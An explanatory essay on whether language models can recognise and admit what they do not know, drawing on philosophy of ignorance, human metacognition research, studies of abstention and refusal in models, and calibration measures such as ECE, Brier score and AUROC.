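# Whether AI can admit ignorance and learn the way people do

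## What admitting ignorance involves

Admitting ignorance means telling someone that one does not know something, because one does not know it. Philosophers have written about it since antiquity, and psychologists study how people judge the limits of their own memory and understanding. Computer scientists came to the subject more recently through chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language and often give a wrong answer where a person would say "I don't know".

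A stranger asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, would almost certainly not know it, would say so at once, and might offer to look it up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put the question to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, and asked for a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such an output a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.

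### Four steps

The passer-by doesn't know the answer. She may notice this, say so, and do something about it, such as reaching for her phone. DeepSeek-V3 also lacked the answer, but its output showed no sign of these three steps.

*Knowledge, true belief, and the gradability of ignorance* (Robert Weston Siscoe, 2024) contrasts a standard view, on which people are ignorant of a fact whenever they do not know it, with a newer view, on which they are ignorant of it whenever they do not truly believe it. If the passer-by picked an autumn date at random, came to believe it and happened to be right, she would have a true belief but not knowledge, so she would be ignorant only on the standard view. That view works better for chatbots, since a program that outputs random dates will be right about once in 365 tries, and nobody would say it knew the answer. A workable test is that a model knows an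 answer when it can produce it reliably.

First-order ignorance is not knowing the answer to a question. Second-order ignorance is also not knowing that one does not know it, which Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary, called "unknown unknowns". *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, a paper on the logic of assertion, defends him against the charge of talking nonsense and sets the notions out in symbols. If K*p* means "one knows that *p*", then one is ignorant whether *p*, written I*p*, when neither K*p* nor K(not-*p*) holds. In Rumsfeld's case, one is ignorant and does not know it, written I*p* and not-K(I*p*). Logicians usually reserve the name "second-order ignorance" for II*p*, being ignorant whether one is ignorant, but in the system the paper uses, anyone in one condition is also in the other. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, argues that under plausible assumptions nobody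 can know that they are in second-order ignorance.

Each of the four steps can happen without the next. Someone who half remembers a birthday and states it confidently doesn't know the answer and hasn't noticed that they don't. A student in an exam may notice and bluff anyway. Kalai and colleagues compare chatbots with such students, who write "September 30" when they know only the season. And most people who say "I don't know" don't go on to look for the answer, which is sensible because few questions are worth a search.

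A pupil who knows the answer can also say "I don't know", out of habit or because she wants the teacher to move on. She uses the same words as the passer-by but admits no ignorance. The word "because" in the definition above separates the two cases. The passer-by would have given the date if she had known it, whereas the pupil would have said "I don't know" either way. The same check works on a machine. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, ask a model who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and then who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The model passes if it declines only the second question. Declining both is over-abstention, which they measure as the share of answerable questions that a model declines.

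### What Socrates claimed

The classic treatment of second-order ignorance is Plato's *Apology*, the speech in which Socrates defends himself before an Athenian court. A friend had asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess had replied that no one was. Socrates did not think himself wise, so he set out to refute her by finding someone wiser. He started with a public man who considered himself wise, as did many other people. Socrates decided that neither of them knew anything fine and good, but that he had one small advantage: "what I do not know I do not think I know either". The poets he questioned next could not explain their own poems. The craftsmen did know their crafts, but this led them to believe they were also wise about the most important matters, so they did not see their ignorance of those.

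The sentence "I know that I know nothing", often attributed to Socrates, appears nowhere in Plato, though later writers such as Cicero and Diogenes Laertius have versions close to it. It contradicts itself, since anyone who knew that would know something. Plato's Socrates does say that he was conscious of knowing practically nothing, but he also tells the court that he knows it is evil and disgraceful to do wrong. He claims only that he does not know certain things and does not believe that he knows them.

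Socratic ignorance is first-order ignorance without the illusion of knowledge. Even a stone meets this definition if it is taken literally, because a stone knows nothing and does not think it does. Socrates earned the description because he had examined himself and other people and found their knowledge lacking. Refraining from inventing a date is not enough to earn a program the same credit.

### How a language model produces an answer

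Whether anything in a chatbot could register a gap depends on how the chatbot arrives at its words. At its centre is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text one piece at a time. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

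P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A language model asked for the capital of France assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris", so repeated attempts agree. If asked for an obscure birthday, it may assign a small probability to each of many dates. Sampling randomly from those dates would give a different one on each attempt, as happened with Kalai's birthday.

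The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes the stages. A model is a network of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, which for text means predicting the next token badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant. Developers do that in post-training, where they give the model example answers to imitate and reward outputs that people prefer or, in fields like mathematics, outputs that a program can check.

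After release, a model's weights normally stay the same until the developer trains it further. The context changes during a conversation. It is the text the model processes, including the question, the earlier exchanges, any web pages the surrounding software has fetched, and the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer. So a model can have an answer in its weights or in its context. A chatbot with a search tool can take the fourth step and look up a birthday, and the date will then stay in the context for the rest of that conversation while the weights remain unchanged.

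A model can give a false answer even when it has the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the question. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the user's prompt. An extrinsic hallucination, like the invented birthdays, contradicts the training data or the outside world.

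### "I don't know" as an output

A language model assigns a probability to "I don't know" as it does to any other string of tokens, and that probability can be high or low for reasons unrelated to whether the model can answer correctly. In the pretraining text, people use the phrase to describe their own knowledge. If a forum user says they don't know Kalai's birthday, the date may still appear elsewhere in the data. Pretraining also doesn't favour the phrase as a way to avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors but would fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of real text.

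Post-training can directly change how often a model admits ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models were rewarded for answering "I don't know" when uncertain. The size of the reward affected the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Developers therefore partly determine how often a model admits ignorance, much as a school can teach its pupils to guess or to leave blanks.

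A model's admission of ignorance can still depend on an internal signal that correlates with not knowing. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten fairly small models just before the first token of the answer. They subtracted the highest score among tokens that open an admission, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", from the highest score among all other tokens. The sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer or admit ignorance in 97.6% of cases. The difference also tended to be larger for answerable questions. When one answerable question was compared with one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the larger difference about 81% of the time, against 50% by chance. Yet the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The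 study counted questions as unanswerable if they had no definite answer or their supporting text was missing, so it did not test whether models recognise when they lack facts that other people know.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) comes closer to that test. It traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and found that the model declines to answer by default. A circuit that is active for any question pushes the model towards stating that it has too little information, and a pattern of activity that responds to familiar names switches that circuit off. The model therefore answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information on. When the researchers activated the familiarity pattern artificially, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.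 The model can also make up an answer without such interference when a name is familiar but it has no facts about the person. Its "I don't know" depended on whether a name was familiar, which usually but not always indicates that the model has the relevant facts. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so other processes may have contributed.

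### Abstention and policy refusal

Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. It differs from a policy refusal, in which a chatbot declines a question it could answer because its developer prohibits the answer. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to pick a front-door lock.

Many researchers use "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts any refusal to answer as abstention, whether the reason lies in the question, the model or human values. Itai and colleagues adopt this scheme and give an example of each. They use the non-existent novel for the model's knowledge, the front-door lock for human values, and "When did *Casino Royale* come out?" for the question itself. More than one film has that name, so a model may know every release date and still need to ask which film the user means. Only the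 novel calls for an admission of ignorance. Without the narrower sense of "abstention" to separate that case from the others, a model would seem to know its limits each time it followed a rule.

A chatbot might answer "I can't help with that" both when asked for a fictional person's phone number, where it has no answer to give (an abstention), and when asked for a real, private person's number, which it is trained not to share (a policy refusal). In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of such requests and compared the internal activity of six models. The shift from answering to declining pointed in a similar direction in both cases, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A classifier trained to detect policy refusals also detected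 abstentions with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions reached only 58 to 63% on policy refusals. Since the mechanisms overlap, training a model to refuse more harmful requests could also change how often it outputs "I don't know", without changing what it knows.

This leaves open how well people and models manage each step. How do people notice that they don't know something, and what stops them from saying so? Are they calibrated, meaning that they are right 70% of the time when they state 70% confidence? What do listeners take "probably" and "I think" to mean? Why do models keep guessing after post-training, and how often do current ones abstain when they should? Does a model's "I don't know" depend on its own uncertainty, or on something that merely correlates with it? Can people or machines know what they don't know? After a gap is found, can a model ask about it out of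 anything like curiosity, and will it retain what it is told after the conversation ends?

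## How people notice and admit that they do not know

The passer-by who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can tell within a second or so that she doesn't know it, without going through all the birthdays she remembers. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, which covers both judging one's own knowledge and acting on that judgement. Children have some of this ability before they can describe it. It also fails in predictable ways, and adults quite often answer questions when they don't know the answer.

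### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides mental activity into two levels. Learning and remembering happen at the object level, and the meta-level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction. A student who realises that he hasn't learned a French word is monitoring, and when he studies it again he is exercising control. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Someone who only speaks learns nothing about the other end, so control needs monitoring. Of the four steps described earlier, noticing that one doesn't know is monitoring, while saying so or looking up the answer is control.

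On one account, a student preparing for an exam decides how well he needs to know each item, studies it, judges how well he knows it, and stops when that judgement reaches the target. Mistakes in monitoring what he knows therefore lead to mistakes in controlling his study. In one experiment, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall everything in a later test, but they recalled only 49%. They may have judged each item while it was still in short-term memory, which doesn't show whether they would remember it later. Preliminary results suggested that people predict their later recall better if they wait a little after studying before they judge.

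The framework may also explain why the passer-by answers so quickly. Contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy* signal that they can answer a question before they have recalled the answer. Nelson and Narens propose that people use a rapid judgement of this kind to decide whether to search their memory. People may answer "no" quickly because they believe they have never come across the information. The passer-by has never heard of Kalai, so she has no reason to search.

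### The feeling of knowing

People who cannot recall an answer often sense that they would recognise it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether this feeling of knowing is accurate. As Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, he asked people general knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer, and then took a multiple-choice test with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the predictions were fairly accurate. Dozens of later studies used the same method or a variant, and the usual finding is that people's predictions are better than chance but far from perfect.

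Some of the inaccuracy comes from the multiple-choice test, because a person with no memory of the answer can still pick Jupiter by luck or by ruling out the other planets. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried a test without alternatives. They flashed the correct answer on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and lengthened the exposure until the person could identify it. The 32 students needed slightly fewer exposures for answers they had felt they knew. The correlation was weak (−0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1), but it suggests that the feeling reflects something in memory and not just skill at multiple choice. People also searched longer before giving up on questions where the feeling was strong. The feeling may have kept them searching, though a longer search might also strengthen the feeling.

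Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that detects directly whether an answer is in memory, much as a computer checks a directory for a file's name before fetching the file. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, argues that no such monitor exists. On his account, when people start to search their memory, fragments come to mind, such as part of a name or an association with it. The more that comes to mind, the more strongly they feel that they know the answer. They cannot check directly whether the fragments are right, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling as much as right ones.

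To test this, Koriat gave 36 psychology students 95 questions. For each question, they wrote down the answer if they knew it and estimated their chance of picking it out from four options. Then they took the multiple-choice test. On questions they had left blank, they chose correctly 64% of the time when their estimate was above their own median and 44% when it was below, so the feeling of knowing was informative overall. But Koriat had deliberately included many questions that tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, fourteen students named someone as the first Roman emperor, and none of them named Augustus. When students left these misleading questions blank but had a strong feeling of knowing, they expected to be right 92% of the time and were right 36% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On these questions, a stronger feeling of knowing was not associated with better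 recognition.

Koriat concludes that people have no access to their memory beyond what they can retrieve from it. The feeling of knowing is usually a good guide because what comes to mind is usually right. One of his results could support Hart instead. Students gave higher estimates after correct answers (95% on average) than after wrong ones (84%), as if they could partly tell the two apart. Koriat suggests that correct answers come to mind more easily and that students responded to this ease. His earlier finding that people retrieve correct information faster supports this explanation.

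The wording of a question can also mislead people about whether they know the answer. AFT's *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't* describes a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Lynne Reder, in which people first did a short task with word pairs such as "golf" and "par". They then saw trivia questions and judged quickly whether they knew the answers. They were more likely to think they did when a question contained words from the earlier task. Claude 3.5 Haiku can make a similar mistake when it recognises a name but has no facts about the person. People also judge their knowledge by fallible cues, so relying on one does not by itself make the model different from them.

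### Infants who ask for help

People begin monitoring their own choices in infancy. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, Goupil and Kouider (2016) found that 12- and 18-month-olds persisted more in a choice when it was correct than when it was wrong. Wrong choices also produced an electrical brain response that accompanies errors in adults. But infants could monitor their choices this way without letting anyone know they were unsure.

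*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) tested whether infants can also communicate their uncertainty. Eighty 20-month-olds sat, one at a time, at a table with two opaque boxes. In eight of ten planned trials, an experimenter hid a toy under one box while the infant watched, drew a curtain in front of the boxes for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and then let the infant point to one. In the other two, the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant could not know where it was. An infant who pointed to the right box got the toy.

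Half of the infants learned beforehand that they could turn to a parent for help. In two training trials with the toy hidden out of their view, the experimenter ignored their pointing and asked the parent where the toy was. The parent waited until the infant looked them in the eye, then pushed the correct box forward. The other infants had matching trials in which the experimenter pushed the box forward and the parent did nothing.

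When infants in the help group pointed, they chose the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% in the control group and 50% by chance. As a share of all trials, the two groups gave about the same number of right answers, but the help group gave fewer wrong ones. The researchers take this to mean that the infants asked for help selectively, to avoid mistakes. If a parent's involvement had only made them keener, they should have given more right answers. Infants in the help group also asked more often when they had not seen the toy hidden. When they had seen it hidden, they asked more often after a longer delay. They were right in 69% of the trials where they had seen the toy hidden, compared with 57% in the control group, so they had not merely learned to avoid the impossible trials.

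Two other explanations seem less likely. One is that the infants had learned through rewards which trials to avoid, but each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and the infants did not ask for help more often as the session went on. The other is that infants turn to a parent for comfort whenever nothing comes to mind. Some infants in the control group looked at their parents, but no more often on the harder trials.

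Monitoring alone does not quite explain the pattern of errors. An infant who has no idea where the toy is will still point to the right box half the time, so asking for help instead should remove about as many right answers as wrong ones. Yet the help group's share of right answers did not fall. With so few infants, this may be chance, or having a parent involved may also have made them more attentive. The increase in requests on harder trials is better evidence of monitoring because it doesn't rely on comparing the two groups, though only 21 infants contributed to that analysis.

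Fourteen of the 40 infants in the help group never asked for help, and they were right 56% of the time, the same as the control group. Those who did ask were right 72% of the time when they pointed. The infants who never asked may have felt sure of themselves, or they may not have understood that they could ask. They tended to have smaller vocabularies, although the difference was not statistically significant.

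Infants as young as 12 months seek help from someone likely to have the answer. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise (2020), in *I don't know but I know who to ask*, showed infants two unfamiliar objects and asked which one went with a made-up word. The infants looked more to an adult who had earlier named objects than to an equally friendly one who had kept saying she didn't know.

### Acting on ignorance and reporting it

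Once children can talk, researchers can compare how children act on their ignorance with what they say about it. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, made this comparison with 36 German children aged three and four. The experimenter put a toy in a box behind a screen. Sometimes the child had seen the toy beforehand and knew what was in the box. Sometimes the child had seen two toys and knew only that one of them was inside, and sometimes the child had seen no toy. An adult called Max, who could not see the box, wanted to know what was in it. The experimenter asked the child to help him, adding that it was fine not to.

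The children agreed to tell Max on 63% of trials when they knew which toy was in the box, 47% when it could be either of two, and 33% when they had seen nothing and so had nothing to tell him. Some of those who agreed after seeing nothing then hesitated or told Max that they didn't know, which the researchers counted as recognising their ignorance.

After a short film, the children went through the same three situations without Max, and the experimenter asked, "Do you know what's inside the box or do you not know?" They judged their knowledge about as accurately as before when they had seen one toy or none, but did much worse when they had seen two, often claiming to know which one was inside. Kim and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier one by Rohwer, Kloo and Perner, which had found that children younger than six tend to overstate their knowledge in this way.

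The children sometimes showed doubt through body language too. Four-year-olds tilted their heads, shrugged or looked away more often when they had seen two toys or none than when they knew the answer. Three-year-olds made such gestures about equally often in all three situations.

Kim and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap between acting and reporting. Children may sense that they are uncertain but not yet connect that feeling with the word "know", which they only partly understand. They may also like to seem knowledgeable, but be more careful when someone is relying on them. The tasks also differ in that a child can answer "yes, I know" without choosing a toy, but has to name one to help Max, and may then discover that she can't choose between the ball and the car.

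The difference in demands would explain why the gap appeared only when children had seen two toys, since a child who has seen none has nothing to name in either task. But the children's success with Max is still metacognitive. As Kim and colleagues point out, a child who holds back because she cannot name a toy is monitoring whether she has something informative to say.

Whichever explanation is right, a child can claim to know something while acting as though she doesn't, so asking people directly is an incomplete test of whether they notice their ignorance. The same is true of language models, whose statements about what they know may not match how they behave when they have to answer.

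### Questions without answers

One way to find out whether people admit ignorance is to ask them something that nobody could know. In *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) discuss a 1980 study in which Hughes and Grieve asked children nonsensical questions. The children tried to answer them without asking what they meant or showing any uncertainty. This matters to anyone who interviews children, especially child witnesses.

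Later work found that the form of the question makes a large difference. *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?* (Waterman, 2000) reports an experiment with 5- to 8-year-olds in which half of the questions called for a yes or no and half were open. *From the archive* (Waterman, 2024), which looks back on the research, explains that children tended to answer "yes" or "no" to nonsensical yes/no questions but were less willing to answer open ones such as "What do feet have for breakfast?" A yes/no question gives the child an answer to pick, as the experimenter's "do you know?" did in the study with Max. An open question makes her supply the content herself, so she is more likely to notice that she doesn't know.

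Adults can help children say "I don't know". In *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, Waterman and Blades (2011) asked children about things they had no information on. They tested two kinds of help: giving instructions before the interview and establishing a "memory narrative". Help could increase appropriate "don't know" answers to yes/no questions. Younger children also gave more correct answers to questions they could answer, so the children had not simply learned to say "don't know" to everything. Waterman and Blades concluded that cognitive factors contribute to children's ability to admit ignorance correctly.

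Some adults give opinions on laws that do not exist. George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law the researchers had made up. According to HuffPost, 20 to 40% of people in their surveys gave an opinion on fictitious or otherwise unknown laws. In one experiment, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion on the invented act from 24% to 4%, which suggests that most people who would otherwise have given an opinion were ready to admit that they had none.

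The polling company YouGov has repeated the experiment online in both the United States and Britain:

| Survey | Invented law | Gave an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues, no way out offered | Public Affairs Act | 24% |
| Bishop and colleagues, way out offered | Public Affairs Act | 4% |
| HuffPost and YouGov, US, "unsure" offered | Public Affairs Act | 15% |
| Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, YouGov, Britain | Public Affairs Act | 18% |
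| HuffPost, US | Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act | 24% |

These opinions depended partly on which politicians the question mentioned. When the American survey said that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When it said that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 4% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats disagreed. People who know nothing about a law can still use a politician's position to guess whether they would like it, which is reasonable when the law is real. Giving an opinion on the act is not quite the same as claiming to know what it contains, so these surveys probably exaggerate how many people believe they know something about it.

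### The cost of saying "I don't know"

Bishop and his colleagues concluded that some people feel social pressure to answer whatever an interviewer asks. The drop from 24% to 4% supports this, because an extra option makes it more acceptable to have no opinion without changing what anyone knows about the law. But the option may also improve people's monitoring by prompting them to check whether they have thought about the issue. Embarrassment in front of an interviewer cannot be the whole explanation, because 15% of respondents in the American YouGov survey still gave an opinion, even though it had no interviewer and offered "unsure" as an answer.

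A columnist wrote in The Irish Times in 2025 about finding it harder over the years to say "I don't know", because people regarded as experts think they ought to know more and fear losing credibility if they admit they don't. Public life rewards confidence, and many media training courses teach people to avoid the phrase by acknowledging the question, moving to safer ground and delivering a prepared message. This is one writer's experience, and it does not establish that audiences think less of people who admit ignorance. Even if the fear is exaggerated, a speaker who expects to lose credibility will still avoid the words.

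Bluffing also has drawbacks. The columnist points out that when a pundit ventures into a field a reader knows well and gets it wrong, the reader may begin to doubt the pundit on everything else. Someone who bluffs also misses a chance to learn. The infants who turned to a parent could get the right box, while those who pointed without knowing had only an even chance of finding the toy. Similarly, the columnist once told a Cambridge professor in an admissions interview, "I'm not sure what a nation-state is." The professor asked a few simple questions to help the columnist work out the meaning, they then discussed whether the nation-state was in decline, and the university offered the columnist a place.

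## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

People can usually express a degree of confidence between a flat answer and "I don't know". A doctor who suspects a diagnosis can put its chance at 70%, and a chatbot can attach a number to its answer in the same way. The number helps a listener only if it matches how often the speaker is right. Koriat's students were far too confident on his misleading questions. Language models also tend to be too confident, though how much depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and how researchers obtain the number.

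### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 70% confidence each time and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches its accuracy. But its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust, because it is the same for the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

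Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measure both qualities with three standard scores. In the formulas, q is the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with more weight on fuller bins:

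ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (q − c)²

For both, lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

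AUROC = P(q of a right answer > q of a wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares three imaginary models that each get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the others (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
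| 96% on every right answer, 92% on every wrong one | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1 |

The model that states 90% or 50% is as well calibrated as the one that always states 70%, and its numbers also help the user decide which answers to rely on. The model that states 96% or 92% is badly overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could keep the answers marked 96% and discard the rest. Replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that level can correct poor calibration, but it cannot distinguish between answers given the same confidence.

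ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins, 92% and 96% fall into the same one and the last model's error is 0.25, but with bins narrow enough to separate them it is 0.30. The Brier score needs no bins, which is one reason why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, make it their main measure. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, its expected Brier score is

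p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule. The other term, p(1 − p), depends on how uncertain the answer is and reaches 0.25 for a coin toss. So a model can improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, without becoming better calibrated.

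### Three ways to get a confidence from a model

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for its next token. On a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities that the next token is A, B, C or D and rescale them to add up to one. If A has 0.60 and the other three letters have 0.30 between them, the confidence in A is 0.60/0.90, or 67%. For open questions, they can use a method called P(True). They have the model answer the question, then show it the question and its answer in a new prompt, ask whether the answer is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".

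Token probabilities have practical drawbacks. A correct answer can have a low probability because the model might have phrased it in many other ways. Models that write out their reasoning have the opposite problem. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C gets a probability near 1 however weak the reasoning was. Damani and colleagues observed this, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) also found it in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Companies also often don't provide the probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could use them for a small open Llama model but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

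Asking the model for a number is simpler. ffrench-Constant and colleagues end each question by asking for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, which works with any chatbot. But the number is itself generated text. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, not how often they are right. All three are affiliated with a company that promotes a rival kind of model, but some evidence supports their objection. Michael and colleagues found that in one test, 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, the round numbers that people also favour, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. An imitated number can still carry information, and the only way to find out whether it does is to compare it with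 accuracy.

Researchers can also put the same question to a model several times and take the share of matching answers as its confidence. For free text they need to decide which answers match. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are three different strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping answers that imply each other and then measuring how spread out the groups are:

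semantic entropy = −sum over meanings of P(meaning) × log₂ P(meaning)

In the simplest version, P(meaning) is the share of samples with that meaning. The three answers about Paris have the same meaning, so their entropy is 0, whereas counting them as distinct strings would give log₂ 3, or about 1.58. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai differ in meaning, so their entropy stays at 1.58. Repeated sampling takes more computation than generating a single answer, and it misses errors that a model makes every time, such as a common misconception it has learned, because their entropy is 0.

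Human confidence may work in a similar way. Koriat proposed that people feel certain when the answers that come to mind agree, as Steyvers and Peters (2025) note in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ considerably. On a set of medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that all models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, with typical values from 90% for Llama 3.1 70B to 100% for GPT-3.5. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters conclude from the wider literature that token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence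 does, though they are not necessarily better calibrated. Michael and colleagues found that for GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was often slightly closer to accuracy than token probabilities were, although written-out reasoning had distorted the token probabilities in that comparison.

### Early results and the effect of post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), used P(True) to check a model's answers. It also used the probability of a token "IK", short for "I know", as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. Larger models tended to have better calibration and discrimination. In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state a percentage confidence along with its answer, using its measured accuracy as the target. If it got 61% of a certain type of arithmetic problem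 right, they trained it to output "61%" on problems of that type. This partly answers the objection that stated confidence can only imitate human writing, since these numbers came from the model's own record.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, and that post-training made the match much worse. This fits what each stage rewards. In pretraining, the model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is another proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its probabilities match real frequencies. Post-training often rewards correct answers, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer. It also rewards answers that people prefer, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this may increase overconfidence if people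 prefer a confident tone.

Later work fits this account. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Xie and colleagues in which models that learned from example answers tended towards calibration, while reward-based methods made models overconfident. Those methods may harm the calibration of token probabilities more than that of stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that, after post-training on human preferences, models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high when the researchers simply asked for it.

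### Models in 2025 and 2026

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

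The sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, *LifeEval*, that varies difficulty and little else. The model gets a person's sex and an age they have already reached. It guesses their age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34% on average when the real chance was under 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81% when the real chance was 92%. The models were less confident when the task was harder, but their confidence changed less than the real probabilities did.

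Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated. Their ECE on *LifeEval* averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. The stated confidence of Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, averaged 80% when its guesses had a 53% chance of being close enough. Some models may have seen the life tables in training, which would help them judge the odds. Even so, a correlation of 0.94 is hard to explain if stated confidence only copies the way people talk.

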